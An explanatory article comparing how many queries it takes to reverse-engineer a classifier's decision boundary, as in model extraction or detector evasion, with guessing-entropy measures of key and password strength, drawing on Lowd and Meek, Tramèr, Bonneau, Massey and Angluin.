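# Reverse-engineering a classifier's decision boundary by queries, compared with guessing a secret key

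## Detectors, decision boundaries and what counts as reversing them

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to a class. Spam filters, malware scanners and programs that look for a hidden watermark in a picture are classifiers with two classes. People usually call them detectors because one class amounts to an alarm. The owner of a detector tends to keep its rule secret, since a spammer who knew a filter's rule could write messages that evade it. But a detector must give answers to be useful, and anyone who can submit inputs and see the answers can try to infer the rule from them. Computer scientists call this reverse-engineering, model extraction or model stealing.

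Reverse-engineering a detector's decision boundary by queries resembles the more familiar attack of guessing a cryptographic key. In both cases the adversary submits something, gets a yes or a no, and tries again. An accepted measure of a key's resistance to this attack is guessing entropy, the average number of guesses needed when the adversary tries candidates from most to least probable. Detectors have no such measure, partly because the queries can't be counted until one specifies the adversary's goal, what the detector returns, which inputs are allowed, and what the adversary knew at the start.

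### A filter with two features

A classifier works on features, the numbers that describe an input. Suppose that a spam filter uses only two of them, the number of links in a message (x₁) and the number of words in capitals (x₂), and flags the message when

3x₁ + x₂ > 12.

The 3 and the 1 are weights and the 12 is a threshold. A message with 5 links and 4 capitalised words scores 19, so the filter flags it. A newsletter with 2 links and 4 capitalised words scores 10 and gets through. On a graph with links on one axis and capitalised words on the other, the messages that score exactly 12 lie on a straight line from 4 links and no capitalised words to no links and 12 capitalised words. This line is the decision boundary, where the filter's answer changes. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, write the same kind of rule for any number of features as w·x > T, where w is the list of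 weights, x the list of features and T the threshold. Such rules are called linear, and many spam filters of the time used them.

A query is an input that the adversary chooses and submits to see the answer. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *query access* as an attacker's ability to send queries to a trained model and obtain its predictions. Learning theorists call these membership queries, and watermarking researchers call them oracle calls. A watermark is a faint pattern that the owner of a picture or recording adds to it, and a watermark detector checks whether the pattern is there. *Forgotten Siblings* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2018) showed that people attacking watermark detectors and people attacking machine-learning classifiers had been working on the same geometrical problem in parallel, mostly without noticing. Evading a classifier corresponds to an oracle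 attack on a watermark detector, and model extraction corresponds to watermark estimation. Quiring and colleagues trained a neural network as a stand-in for a watermark detector called Broken Arrows and altered 250 marked pictures until the network no longer recognised them. The real detector then missed the watermark in all 250. However, a learned boundary has to follow its training data, while a watermark designer has more freedom over the boundary's shape, so a query count from one field needs checking before it is applied to the other.

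### A 128-bit key beside 128 weights

A 128-bit login key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the login system accepts exactly one of them. It can be compared with a detector that has 128 features and a secret weight for each, and that flags an input when w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂₈x₁₂₈ > T. If a computer stores each weight as a 32-bit number, the weights take up 4,096 bits, so the detector's secret is 32 times as long as the key.

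The length of a secret is a poor guide to how many queries it takes to recover. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues extracted linear models from Amazon's commercial prediction service. They had trained the target models themselves, as stand-ins for a victim's. One model, trained on images of digits, took 650 queries, and another took 1,485. The copies agreed with the originals on all the inputs tested. These counts are tiny compared with the roughly 10³⁸ guesses needed to find a 128-bit key, but they apply to a particular goal and to a service that returned far more than a yes or a no. A different goal or a different kind of output changes the count, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

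### What the adversary wants

An attacker guessing a secret key has one goal, but an attacker extracting a detector may have any of several. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) arranges these goals on a scale that later work such as *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) still uses. Exact extraction means obtaining the same architecture with the same weights. Functionally equivalent extraction means obtaining a copy that gives the same answer as the original on every possible input. In fidelity extraction, the copy should agree with the original as often as possible on inputs from a chosen distribution. For task accuracy, the easiest goal, the copy should give the *true* answer, so it need not repeat the original's mistakes and may do better.

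Jagielski and colleagues call exact extraction a strawman, and the small filter illustrates why. A filter with weights 6 and 2 and threshold 24 flags the same messages as one with weights 3 and 1 and threshold 12, so no sequence of yes-or-no answers can distinguish them. Because links and words are counted in whole numbers, raising the threshold from 12 to 12.5 would not change any answer either. An evaluator who counted the filter as broken only if an adversary found its exact parameters would therefore wrongly call it secure against any number of queries. Exact extraction is still sometimes worth considering. In logistic regression, a linear rule that turns the weighted sum into a probability, that probability determines the scale of the weights, and Tramèr and colleagues recovered exact coefficients in some cases. An owner who fears that the parameters reveal something about the training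 data also has reason to ask whether they can be recovered.

For most purposes, a copy within some tolerance ε is the more sensible goal. The adversary can then try out as many messages as it likes on the copy without being observed. The meaning of ε depends on how one measures the distance between the copy and the original. Lowd and Meek compare weights, and require each to be correct to within a factor of 1 + ε. Tramèr and colleagues count disagreements, and distinguish test error, the share of disagreements on inputs like those the model normally handles, from uniform error, the share on inputs drawn evenly from the whole feature space. The two errors can differ greatly. If both features of the small filter range from 0 to 100, the unflagged messages fill a triangle of area ½ × 4 × 12 = 24 inside a square of area 10,000. A "copy" that flags everything disagrees with the filter on only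 0.24% of the square, so it passes any test with a uniform tolerance of 1%, and the adversary can build it without any queries. But its test error is close to 100%, because nearly all ordinary mail lies in the triangle.

An accurate copy can still have low fidelity on the inputs that the original gets wrong. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, trained copies of image classifiers on labels obtained by query, then compared each copy with its original separately on the images that the original classified correctly and incorrectly. For one target, the copy reproduced 94.83% of the correct answers but only 43.57% of the incorrect ones. This hardly matters to someone who wants to run a rival service, but it may matter a good deal to someone who wants to get past a detector, because they are looking for the detector's mistakes.

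Someone who only wants to evade the detector may not need a copy of it. They need one input that serves their purpose and isn't flagged, and they can find it without knowing the boundary. For example, they could start with the message that has 5 links and 4 capitalised words and delete one link at a time. The score is 16 with 4 links, 13 with 3 and 10 with 2, so the third query gets through. The adversary has learned that links count against a message and almost nothing else about the weights. An evaluator who reported the number of queries needed to locate the whole line as the filter's strength would have overstated it for this adversary. Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018) add in *'Security Theater'* that even an evader who does model the boundary can use a crude linear approximation of a curved one and compensate for the failures by sending more attacks.

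That definition depends on what counts as "acceptable", since an empty email passes the filter but sells nothing. Lowd and Meek use a cost function that adds up a message's departures from the one the adversary would ideally send, and they ask for an unflagged message of minimal or nearly minimal cost. They also note that if all messages have the same cost, an adversary who already has one unflagged message needs no queries. So a claim that a detector "can be evaded in n queries" means little without the cost the adversary was willing to accept.

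The most modest goal is to learn only what type of algorithm the classifier uses. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) mentions attacks that aim to learn facts such as the training method or whether a network contains convolutions (filters that it slides across an image). Such facts do not reveal the secret itself, but they can make the boundary easier to work out. Someone who knows that the small filter is linear needs just two points on the boundary, say 4 links with no capitals and 12 capitals with no links, to draw the entire line. If the filter's type is unknown, those two points do not determine the rest of the boundary.

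### What comes back

At minimum, a detector returns a label-only answer, either flagged or not flagged. Jagielski and colleagues list progressively richer answers: the label with a confidence score, the scores of the few most likely classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw numbers from which the model computes its scores.

Suppose an attacker sends the small filter an empty message, one with a single link, and one with a single capitalised word. If the filter returns the weighted sum minus the threshold, the answers are −12, −9 and −11. The first gives the threshold, and the differences from it give the weights 3 and 1, so the attacker knows the whole rule. If the filter returns only labels, all three answers are "not flagged", which countless other lines would also have produced. The same arithmetic works at any size. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a logistic regression with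 d features has d + 1 unknowns, and that d + 1 random queries with confidence values will, with high probability, determine them. For the detector with 128 weights, that means 129 queries. Using labels alone, they still obtained copies that matched on more than 99% of the input space, but needed up to 100 times as many queries for the more complex models.

Label-only access is the natural assumption for a spam filter or a watermark reader, because users see only a verdict. If the interface also exposes scores, the analysis should assume access to them, and an evaluator should check whether it does instead of taking the designer's word. For example, if the mail server writes the spam score into a message header, a query count based on label-only access does not apply.

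Answers may also be noisy. Suppose the filter reverses one answer in ten at random. An adversary who locates the boundary by repeated halving will continue searching in the wrong half after a single false answer. Sending each query three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, but triples the number of queries. This works only if the filter draws new noise each time it answers. If the noise is a fixed function of the input, repeating a query returns the same false answer, so results from an evaluation that simulated fresh noise don't apply.

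Delaying the verdict doesn't change how many queries an attacker needs, but it makes the attack take longer. A spammer who checks a test mailbox for the verdict once a day needs twenty days for twenty queries if each depends on the previous answer, but one day if they can all be sent together. When delay is the main obstacle, the useful measure is the number of rounds, where a round is a batch of queries sent together.

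### What may go in

Most mathematical results about linear boundaries let the adversary submit any list of real numbers. This assumption favours the adversary, but it is correct for some services, which expect the customer to compute the features and send them in. Tramèr and colleagues call these direct queries. With indirect queries, the adversary sends a text or an image, and a program they may not know turns it into features. That program normally maps many inputs to the same features. Suppose the small filter counts a shortened link as two. An adversary who sends two shortened links and 4 capitalised words believes they have tested the point (2, 4), when the filter has classified the point (4, 4) and flagged it. Every inference from that answer is then slightly off, and more queries of the same sort will not correct the error.

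Linear classifiers are harder to reverse-engineer when their features are yes-or-no instead of continuous. Suppose the two features record only whether a message contains links and whether it contains capitals, and the threshold is lowered to 2. Of the four possible messages, the filter flags the two with links and passes the two without, whether or not they contain capitals. A weight of 1 for capitals gives the same four answers as a weight of −½, so queries cannot reveal even the sign of that weight. Lowd and Meek proved that, for a linear classifier with yes-or-no features, deciding whether a given feature can ever change the outcome is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method for it. With continuous features, they could estimate all the weights in a number of queries that grows only polynomially. Their hardness result does not show that a classifier is protected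 from evasion, because an evader has no use for a feature that never changes the outcome.

The strictest rule allows only valid inputs, such as real emails or plausible images, and it is also the realistic one for most deployed detectors. Quiring and colleagues observe that many attacks on watermark detectors move in random directions or set pixels to constant values, which produces pictures no ordinary user would submit. Query counts based on such pictures do not apply to a detector that rejects them. But if a detector accepts them, an evaluator who tests only with natural photographs will miss the attack that needs the fewest queries.

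### What the adversary knows beforehand

Lowd and Meek assume that their adversary knows the features and the cost function and has one flagged message and one unflagged one. They admit that knowledge of the features is an idealisation, but think it reasonable to assume the two examples, since anyone with an inbox has legitimate mail and a spammer has spam. Sethi and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the number, range and type of the features, from published case studies or educated guessing, but not the type of classifier or its training data. It is prudent to assume that the adversary knows a lot, because documentation leaks and employees leave. However, this leaves out the work of discovering the features, which may need queries of its own.

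Leaving the adversary's single unflagged example out of the assumptions would make the small filter look stronger than it is. In the filter's square, where both features lie between 0 and 100, a random point is unflagged with probability 0.0024, so an adversary with no example needs about 417 random queries on average to find one. Starting with one unflagged newsletter saves the adversary those queries.

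In the extreme case, reversing a detector is as hard as guessing a key. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier on yes-or-no features that flags every input except two. An adversary who has one of the two and would prefer the other can only guess. With 128 features there are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, as many as there are possible login keys. So no theorem can show that every detector is easy to reverse. But this one would flag practically all legitimate mail, so nobody would use it as a spam filter.

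### Access to realistic data

People who copy large classifiers usually submit many inputs and train a new model on the answers, and they tend to report the number of queries as a measure of how good the attack is. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that this number mostly reflects how much realistic data the attacker had at the start.

Their reasoning begins with a boundary in the plane, the line y = αx. The attacker needs only the stretch between x = 20 and x = 80, where real inputs lie. If the line continues unchanged on both sides, two points taken anywhere on it are enough to find it. If the owner bends the boundary outside the stretch by adding one unrelated segment on each side, an attacker who does not know where the real inputs lie has five parameters to estimate and needs at least six points. Two further segments on each side raise the figure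 to ten, although the stretch the attacker needs is unchanged. The same is true of the small filter. If real mail never has more than 10 links or 20 capitalised words, it occupies 2% of the square, and an adversary who samples the square evenly sends 98 of every 100 queries to regions where the owner could have put any rule.

Experiments on image and text classifiers support this. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, an attacker who queried with a random tenth of the victim's training data reached 79.21% accuracy, and one who used half the data reached 92.09%, against the victim's 95.54%. A well-known attack that starts without any real pictures needs 20 million queries. Shafran and colleagues calculate that if labelling the whole set honestly costs $2,400, the attack with 20 million queries saves money only when a query costs less than $0.00012, while an attacker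 with 3,000 real pictures breaks even at $0.80 per query. When they altered the victim to give plausible but false answers to unfamiliar inputs, attacks that relied on such inputs lost much of their advantage, though less so in some of the language tests.

Shafran and colleagues also found that an attacker with real data does about equally well with full scores, with labels alone, or with the true labels from the data set, so the victim serves only as a labelling service. Tramèr and colleagues measured a hundredfold difference between scores and labels, and a survey of 44 papers by Oliynyk and colleagues reports that every paper comparing the two found scores more useful. The disagreement is smaller than it seems because the attacks differ. Solving equations for the parameters depends on the precision of a score, whereas training a copy on thousands of natural pictures depends mainly on the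 pictures. Shafran and colleagues did see some benefit from scores when the attacker had few pictures.

More recent work shows that attackers without data do not always need millions of queries. Oliynyk and colleagues created artificial pictures with an image generator and used at most 45,000 label-only queries, fewer than the pictures in the victim's training set. For one victim and one type of copy, the agreement between copy and victim at equal budgets was as follows.

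| Pictures used as queries | 1,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own data set | 81.31% | 91.71% |
| A similar public data set | 68.76% | 87.83% |
| Artificial pictures | 65.86% | 78.78% |

A thousand queries with the right pictures produced a better copy than 45,000 with artificial ones, and the same held for the other two victims attacked with this type of copy. The new result therefore weakens the figure of 20 million but not the main argument. The attack is also arguably not strictly data-free, since the image generator itself learned from a great many real pictures. Relying on artificial pictures would also have led the attacker to overestimate how closely the copy matched the victim. After 1,000 queries, the attacker would have measured 88.66% agreement on more pictures from the generator, when agreement on real ones was 65.86%. An evaluator who plays the attacker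 with synthetic inputs can make the same mistake.

The argument is weaker for the detector with 128 secret weights if the adversary may submit arbitrary vectors. A linear boundary is the same flat surface everywhere, so the adversary can learn as much about the weights from a query far from any real email as from one close to it. This advantage shrinks if the adversary may submit only valid emails. If two of the 128 features always rise and fall together in real emails, the adversary can at most learn the combined effect of their weights. That is still enough to predict the detector's answers on real emails.

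## How the strength of a secret key is measured

The 128-bit login key is easier to assess than the detector with 128 weights, because cryptographers settled long ago what an attacker may know about a key. An attacker with no better method uses brute force, submitting one key after another until the login system accepts one. Brute force always works eventually, so the strength of the key depends on how many attempts it takes.

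### A public method and a secret key

Counting attempts makes sense only if the key is the one thing the attacker lacks. In 1883 August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers, the second of which was that a system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon put the same idea as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, that the security of a system must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that everything else, including the algorithm, counts as public knowledge.

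A secret algorithm may well delay an attacker, but nobody can calculate for how long, and if it leaks, the owner has to replace the whole system. A key is easier to replace, as Kerckhoffs's third principle requires.

The attacker of the login system therefore knows that the key has 128 bits, how the system checks it and how its owner generated it. The owner has to draw the key at random from all possible values. If a faulty generator can produce only 2²⁰ different keys, an attacker who knows about the fault will need about 524,000 guesses on average, even though every key is still 128 bits long. In 2008, a fault of this kind was found in the version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, distributed with the Linux systems Debian and Ubuntu.

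### Shannon entropy, min-entropy and guessing entropy

Suppose that a secret has n possible values, numbered from the most to the least probable, so that p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₙ. Shannon entropy measures the average uncertainty about the secret, in bits:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ).

Min-entropy, also in bits, depends only on the most probable value:

H∞ = −log₂ p₁.

Guessing entropy, counted in guesses, is the secret's average position in the numbered list:

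G = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + … + n·pₙ.

Each value of a fair 128-bit key has probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so the Shannon entropy and the min-entropy are both 128 bits. The right key is equally likely to be at any position in the search, so the guessing entropy is (2¹²⁸ + 1)/2, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸ guesses. A computer that tested a hundred trillion keys per second would need about 5 × 10¹⁶ years on average. *Improved Metrics for Obfuscated Chips* uses the same formula for combinations of n bits and adds that an attacker who knows how the bits correlate should first sort the combinations by probability.

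The three measures can indicate different strengths when some values are more likely than others. Suppose the users of a system choose among eight passwords. Half of them choose "123456", a quarter "password", an eighth "qwerty" and a sixteenth "letmein", and one user in 64 chooses each of the four remaining passwords. The Shannon entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + 1/16·4 + 4·(1/64·6) = 2 bits. The min-entropy is 1 bit, because the first guess succeeds half the time. The guessing entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + 1/16·4 + 1/64·(5 + 6 + 7 + 8), or about 2.03 guesses.

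| Secret | Shannon entropy | Min-entropy | Guessing entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair 128-bit key | 128 bits | 128 bits | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ guesses |
| Eight equally likely passwords | 3 bits | 3 bits | 4.5 guesses |
| Four equally likely passwords | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2.5 guesses |
| The skewed list of eight | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2.03 guesses |

The last two secrets have the same Shannon entropy but take different numbers of guesses to find. Bonneau, in *The science of guessing* (2012), explains why Shannon entropy is the wrong measure for guessing. It gives the average number of questions needed when each question can ask whether the secret is in any group of values, but a login system lets an attacker test only one value at a time.

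### Massey's bound

Shannon entropy does still set a minimum for guessing entropy. Rioul, in *Variations on a Theme by Massey*, credits the cryptographer James Massey with proposing guessing entropy as a measure of an attacker's difficulty. Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, proved in a single page that

G ≥ ¼ · 2^H + 1, provided that H is at least 2 bits.

To prove the bound, Massey fixes the average number of guesses at some value A and finds the distribution with that average that has the highest Shannon entropy. This is the geometric distribution, in which each candidate is less probable than the one before it by a constant factor. If its entropy is at least 2 bits, that entropy is at most log₂(A − 1) + 2. Every other distribution with the same average has lower entropy, so the same limit applies to it, and solving for A gives the bound.

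The condition on H is necessary. If almost everyone chose "123456", the entropy would be close to zero and the attacker would need barely more than one guess on average, but the formula would put the minimum at 1.25 or more.

For the skewed list of eight passwords, the bound gives 2 guesses, just under the true 2.03. For the fair key, it gives 2¹²⁶ + 1, about half the true figure. *Guesswork, large deviations and Shannon entropy* (Christiansen and Duffy, 2012) notes that the bound is not tight in general. But a factor of two hardly matters for a 128-bit key, and the error is on the safe side because the bound never exceeds the true figure.

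Massey showed that there is no such bound in the other direction, since a secret can have almost no Shannon entropy and still take arbitrarily many guesses on average. Suppose a manufacturer ships routers with a standard password, and 999 owners in 1,000 keep it. The remaining owner picks one of 1,999,999 other passwords, all equally likely. The Shannon entropy is about 0.03 bits. The first guess succeeds 99.9% of the time, but the other cases take about a million guesses each on average, which raises the overall average to 1,001. If only one owner in a million changes the password, and chooses among two billion, the average is still 1,001 but the entropy falls to about 0.00005 bits.

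A low Shannon entropy therefore does not prove that a secret is easy to guess on average. However, an attacker who tries one password on each of these routers gets into nearly all of them, so an average of 1,001 guesses seems a poor reason to call them well protected.

### Why averages mislead for passwords

Real passwords are much like the routers. In 2009 someone leaked 32 million passwords from the gaming website RockYou. The most popular was "123456", but Bonneau found that more than twenty users, over one in 2²¹, seemed to have chosen random strings of 128 bits. Guessing such a string takes about 2¹²⁷ attempts, so these users alone raise the average number of attempts per password to at least 2¹⁰⁶. By that average, RockYou's passwords would be about as strong as a random key of 107 bits.

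An attacker with many accounts to choose from would simply give up on those users. Bonneau therefore uses measures of partial guessing, which describe an attacker who stops early. The success rate λ_β is the share of accounts that the β most popular passwords open:

λ_β = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_β.

The work factor μ_α is the smallest number of guesses per account that opens at least a share α of the accounts. Bonneau's own addition, α-guesswork, allows for the fact that the attacker stops guessing at an account once it opens. If μ guesses open a share λ of the accounts, the average number per account is

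G_α = (1 − λ)·μ + 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + … + μ·p_μ.

In the list of eight passwords, an attacker who wants to open three quarters of the accounts needs to try the two most popular passwords, so the work factor is 2. Half the accounts open on the first guess and a quarter on the second. The attacker also makes two guesses on each of the remaining quarter, which stay locked, so the average is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 guesses per account.

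To make these numbers comparable with keys, Bonneau converts each into an effective key length, the length of a random key that would resist the same attack equally well. For the success rate λ_β, this length is log₂(β/λ_β).

Earlier researchers had mostly run cracking programs on samples of passwords, so their results depended on the program as much as on the passwords. Bonneau reports that one team cracked a set of passwords a hundred times more efficiently than an earlier analyst had, just by using a better word list. His own measures need only the frequency of each password. With Yahoo's cooperation, he collected these frequencies from 69,301,337 users over 48 hours in May 2011. The collecting program combined every password with a secret random value, scrambled the result irreversibly and later destroyed the value, so he could count identical passwords without being able to read them.

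| Attacker's plan | Guesses per account | Accounts opened | Effective key length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try the most popular password | 1 | 1.08% | 6.5 bits |
| Try the ten most popular | 10 | about 1.8% | 9.1 bits |
| Open a quarter of the accounts | up to about 55,000 | 25% | 17.7 bits |
| Open half | up to about 2.1 million | 50% | 22.0 bits |
| Open three quarters | up to about 106 million | 75% | 27.1 bits |

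For a fair 128-bit key, every row would show 128 bits, because an attacker who settles for a smaller chance of success gains no efficiency. One number therefore describes a fair key completely, while passwords need a curve. Bonneau's rule of thumb gives two points on that curve. Passwords provide about 10 bits of security against an online attacker, who has to send each guess to the login system and gets only a few. They provide about 20 bits against an offline attacker who has stolen the file of scrambled passwords, can test guesses on their own computers and wants to break into half the accounts.

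The upper rows of the table are more reliable than the lower ones. The most popular passwords occurred often enough for their frequencies to be measured, but 42.5% of the sample consisted of passwords that occurred only once, so a larger sample would have turned up new ones. Bonneau had to fit a statistical model to estimate the guessing needed to open half the accounts or more, and a test showed that the model does not describe the data exactly. Even so, samples of 500,000 users gave the same results to within 1 bit. This method can't estimate the average over all passwords, because confirming that a few strange strings are 128-bit random keys would take a sample many times larger than 2¹²⁸. The figures also come from users who chose their passwords under very few restrictions, and a stricter policy might have produced stronger ones.

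### Passwords in NIST's guidelines

*Recommendation for Electronic Authentication* (Burr, Polk and Dodson, 2004), NIST's Special Publication 800-63 on logging in to government services, estimated a password's entropy from its length and the types of characters in it. It rated an ordinary eight-character password at 18 bits. According to Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005), the guideline limited the chance that an attacker would guess a password during its lifetime to 1 in 1,024 at the lowest level of assurance and 1 in 16,384 at the next. A system with 18-bit passwords could therefore allow 2¹⁸/2¹⁰ = 256 guesses at the lowest level, but only 2¹⁸/2¹⁴ = 16 at the next.

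This calculation treats the password as a random 18-bit key. Ten guesses at such a key succeed about once in 26,000 attempts, whereas ten guesses per account opened about one Yahoo account in 55. The comparison isn't exact, because Yahoo never required more than six characters and set no minimum for many users, but two missing characters can hardly explain a gap this large. Matt Weir and colleagues had already tested the NIST model on leaked passwords, and Security Boulevard's *new paper on password security metrics* (2010) includes Weir's conclusion that the model did not match how people choose passwords. NIST was slow to drop the model. When a revision came out in December 2011, Morgan (2011), in *Password scheme design tool*, remarked on a mailing list that its appendix still had a lot of material on password entropy.

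The June 2017 revision dropped the estimate. NIST now also advised against complexity rules and against making people change their passwords regularly, according to Schneier's summary in *Changes in Password Best Practices*.

The current text, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), goes further in the same direction. A password must have at least 15 characters if it is an account's only protection, and at least eight if it is used with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. Services may not demand particular mixtures of characters. They must reject passwords on a list of common or leaked ones and limit the number of failed attempts. The appendix, *Strength of Passwords*, calls it "challenging" to estimate the entropy of passwords that users choose, and relies mainly on length instead. Length alone is a crude guide, since "passwordpassword" has 16 characters, and this is one reason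 for the list of forbidden passwords.

NIST still measures strength in bits when a machine randomly generates a secret. For example, a service must limit failed attempts if the login code it sends to a phone has fewer than 64 random bits, and the usual six-digit code has about 20.

### What guessing entropy requires

Guessing entropy can serve as a standard measure of key strength because three conditions hold. Anyone applying it to another secret, such as a detector's weights, first has to check that they hold there too.

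To measure a key's strength, an evaluator must know the probability of every candidate. A sound random generator gives each 128-bit key a probability of exactly 2⁻¹²⁸, and the evaluator can verify this by examining the generator, without seeing any keys. For passwords, nobody knows the probabilities of the rare ones, which contribute most to the average used to measure strength.

The attacker must also be able to list the candidates and try them in order. The possible 128-bit keys are the numbers from 0 to 2¹²⁸ − 1, and since all are equally likely, any order will do. The list may be infinite, as it is in Massey's proof, but it must have a first entry, a second and so on. A secret that could be any point on a continuous line cannot be listed this way. For passwords, a slightly wrong order does little harm. Bonneau simulated attackers who used the 1,000 most popular passwords of one language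 group against another. The worst combination, a Vietnamese list against French speakers, opened a little over a fifth as many accounts as the French speakers' own list. A single worldwide list never reduced the number of accounts opened by more than a factor of 2.2.

Finally, the attacker must have a test that shows only whether a guess is right or wrong. Without a test, the attacker could not recognise the right key. This is why brute force fails against a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once, because the possible keys turn the encrypted text into every possible message of that length. If the test also gave hints, such as whether the right key is a larger or smaller number, the attacker could rule out many candidates at once. Without such hints, each wrong guess rules out only itself, so the number of guesses equals the position of the right key in the list.

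## What one answer reveals about a key and about a boundary

A login check is a classifier that accepts one key and rejects all others. One can therefore compare a key directly with a detector's boundary, provided both have the same number of equally likely values and the attacker sees only a yes or a no.

### Halving and guessing

The simplest detector has one feature and one threshold. The small spam filter becomes such a detector if nobody uses capitals, because it then flags every message with more than 4 links. Suppose an attacker knows that the threshold is a whole number from 0 to 127 and sends a message with 64 links. The filter flags it, so the threshold is at most 63, which rules out half of the candidates. The filter also flags messages with 32, 16 and 8 links, passes one with 4, and flags those with 6 and 5. After these seven queries, 4 is the only threshold left. This method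 is called halving, or binary search.

A seven-bit key also has 128 possible values, but finding it takes 64.5 guesses on average. With 2¹²⁸ possible thresholds, finding the right one by repeatedly halving the range takes 128 queries, while a 128-bit key takes about 2¹²⁷ guesses on average, which is its guessing entropy. Each additional bit adds one query to the threshold search and doubles the average number of guesses for the key.

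Both secrets have 128 bits of entropy, so the difference in the number of queries needed to find them comes from how evenly a query can split the candidate set, which is all the secrets still consistent with the answers so far. A well-chosen query to the threshold detector rules out half of the candidates whatever the answer, while a wrong guess at the key rules out only that one key.

Halving works only if the attacker sees each answer before choosing the next query. An attacker who had to send all the queries in one batch would need 2¹²⁸ − 1 of them, as many as guessing the key takes in the worst case. Two neighbouring thresholds give different answers at just one input, so the batch would have to cover nearly every position. But a few rounds remove most of this protection. With 16 rounds, the attacker can cut the remaining range into 256 parts each time, using 255 queries per round and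 4,080 in total.

### Bits per answer

The information in a yes-or-no answer depends on the share p of the candidates that would produce a yes. If all candidates are equally likely, the answer gives on average

I = p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits.

A halving query has p = ½ and gives exactly 1 bit, the most that any yes-or-no answer can give on average. The first guess at a 128-bit key has p = 2⁻¹²⁸. A yes would give 128 bits but is extremely unlikely, and a no gives about 4 × 10⁻³⁹ bits, so the average is about 4 × 10⁻³⁷ bits. One halving query gives as much information as about 10³⁶ such guesses. Later guesses give more because fewer keys remain, but a guess gives a full bit only once the attacker has ruled out all but two keys.

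### A password check that leaks

Some checks fall between these two cases. A password of 8 characters, each drawn at random from 64 symbols, has 64⁸ = 2⁴⁸ possible values, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. An attacker who learns only whether a guess is right needs half that many guesses on average.

Suppose the check also reveals how many leading characters are correct. This can happen by accident if the program compares characters one at a time, stops at the first wrong one, and takes measurably longer the further it gets. The attacker then tries up to 64 symbols in the first position until the count rises, keeps the one that raised it, and moves on to the second position. The whole password takes at most 8 × 64 = 512 trials, and about 260 on average.

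The leak splits one secret with 64⁸ possible values into eight secrets with 64 values each, which the attacker can find separately. Each of the eight is still a small key, because a wrong guess rules out only the symbol tried. The first answer from the leaking check gives about 0.12 bits, well below the 1 bit from a halving query but far more than the roughly 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ bits from a silent check's first answer. An evaluator who looked only at the password's 48 bits would miss this difference.

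### Angluin's query model

Angluin (1988) modeled problems of this kind in *Queries and Concept Learning*. A learner has a list of possible sets and must identify the one a teacher holds. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given input is in the teacher's set. For a detector, each set on the list would contain the inputs that one candidate rule flags.

Angluin considered the case where each set contains a single string of n bits, which is equivalent to guessing a key. She proved that the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries. In her proof, a teacher who has not yet settled on a string answers no to every query and crosses the queried string off the list. Each query removes at most one string, and the learner cannot stop while two remain, because either could be the right one.

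Most other kinds of question do not help. Angluin also lets the learner propose a whole set and ask, for example, whether it is the right set or whether it overlaps with the right set. If the learner may propose only sets with one string, the count stays at 2ⁿ − 1. The exception is a query that asks whether the proposed set contains the right set and, if it does not, requires the teacher to name a missing element. That element can only be the key, so one query is enough.

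These counts are for exact identification. Angluin shows that if the learner's copy only has to be right on most inputs drawn from some distribution, the number of random examples needed for single-string sets grows only linearly with n. If the right string appears among the examples, the learner outputs it. Otherwise it can output any string that has not appeared, because a string common enough to matter would probably have appeared. An approximate copy is useless for a login key, since a copy that rejects everything is almost always right but lets nobody in. Partial knowledge of a threshold is still useful, because ten queries confine it to 1/1,024 of its range, and a copy built from them errs on less than 0.1% of inputs drawn uniformly from the full range.

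### The minimum number of queries

Finding any secret among N candidates takes at least log₂ N yes-or-no queries in the worst case, because q answers can form at most 2^q different sequences. If there are more candidates than sequences, at least two candidates share a sequence, and the attacker can't tell them apart. Bshouty (2017), in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, adds that this minimum drops by at most one query if the attacker chooses queries at random and needs to succeed only three times in four.

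The minimum is 128 queries for both the threshold and the key, so it doesn't show how hard the key is to find. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) explains that log₂ N queries are enough when the attacker can ask arbitrary questions, because some question always divides the list of candidates in half. An attacker querying a classifier can ask only how it labels a given input, and each input to a login check tests a single key.

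A query does not have to split the candidates exactly in half. In *Uniform Characterizations of Polynomial-query Learnabilities*, Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues call a query good if it rules out at least a share β of the candidates whatever the answer. After t good queries, at most a fraction (1 − β)^t of the original candidates remains. The same calculation appears in *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (2026). The following table applies it to 2¹²⁸ candidates, assuming every query gets the less helpful answer.

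| Share ruled out by the less helpful answer | Average information per answer | Queries that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 128 |
| 1/10 | 0.47 bits | 843 |
| 1/100 | 0.08 bits | about 8,800 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.00002 bits | about 89 million |
| One candidate (a key) | 4 × 10⁻³⁷ bits at first | 2¹²⁸ − 1 |

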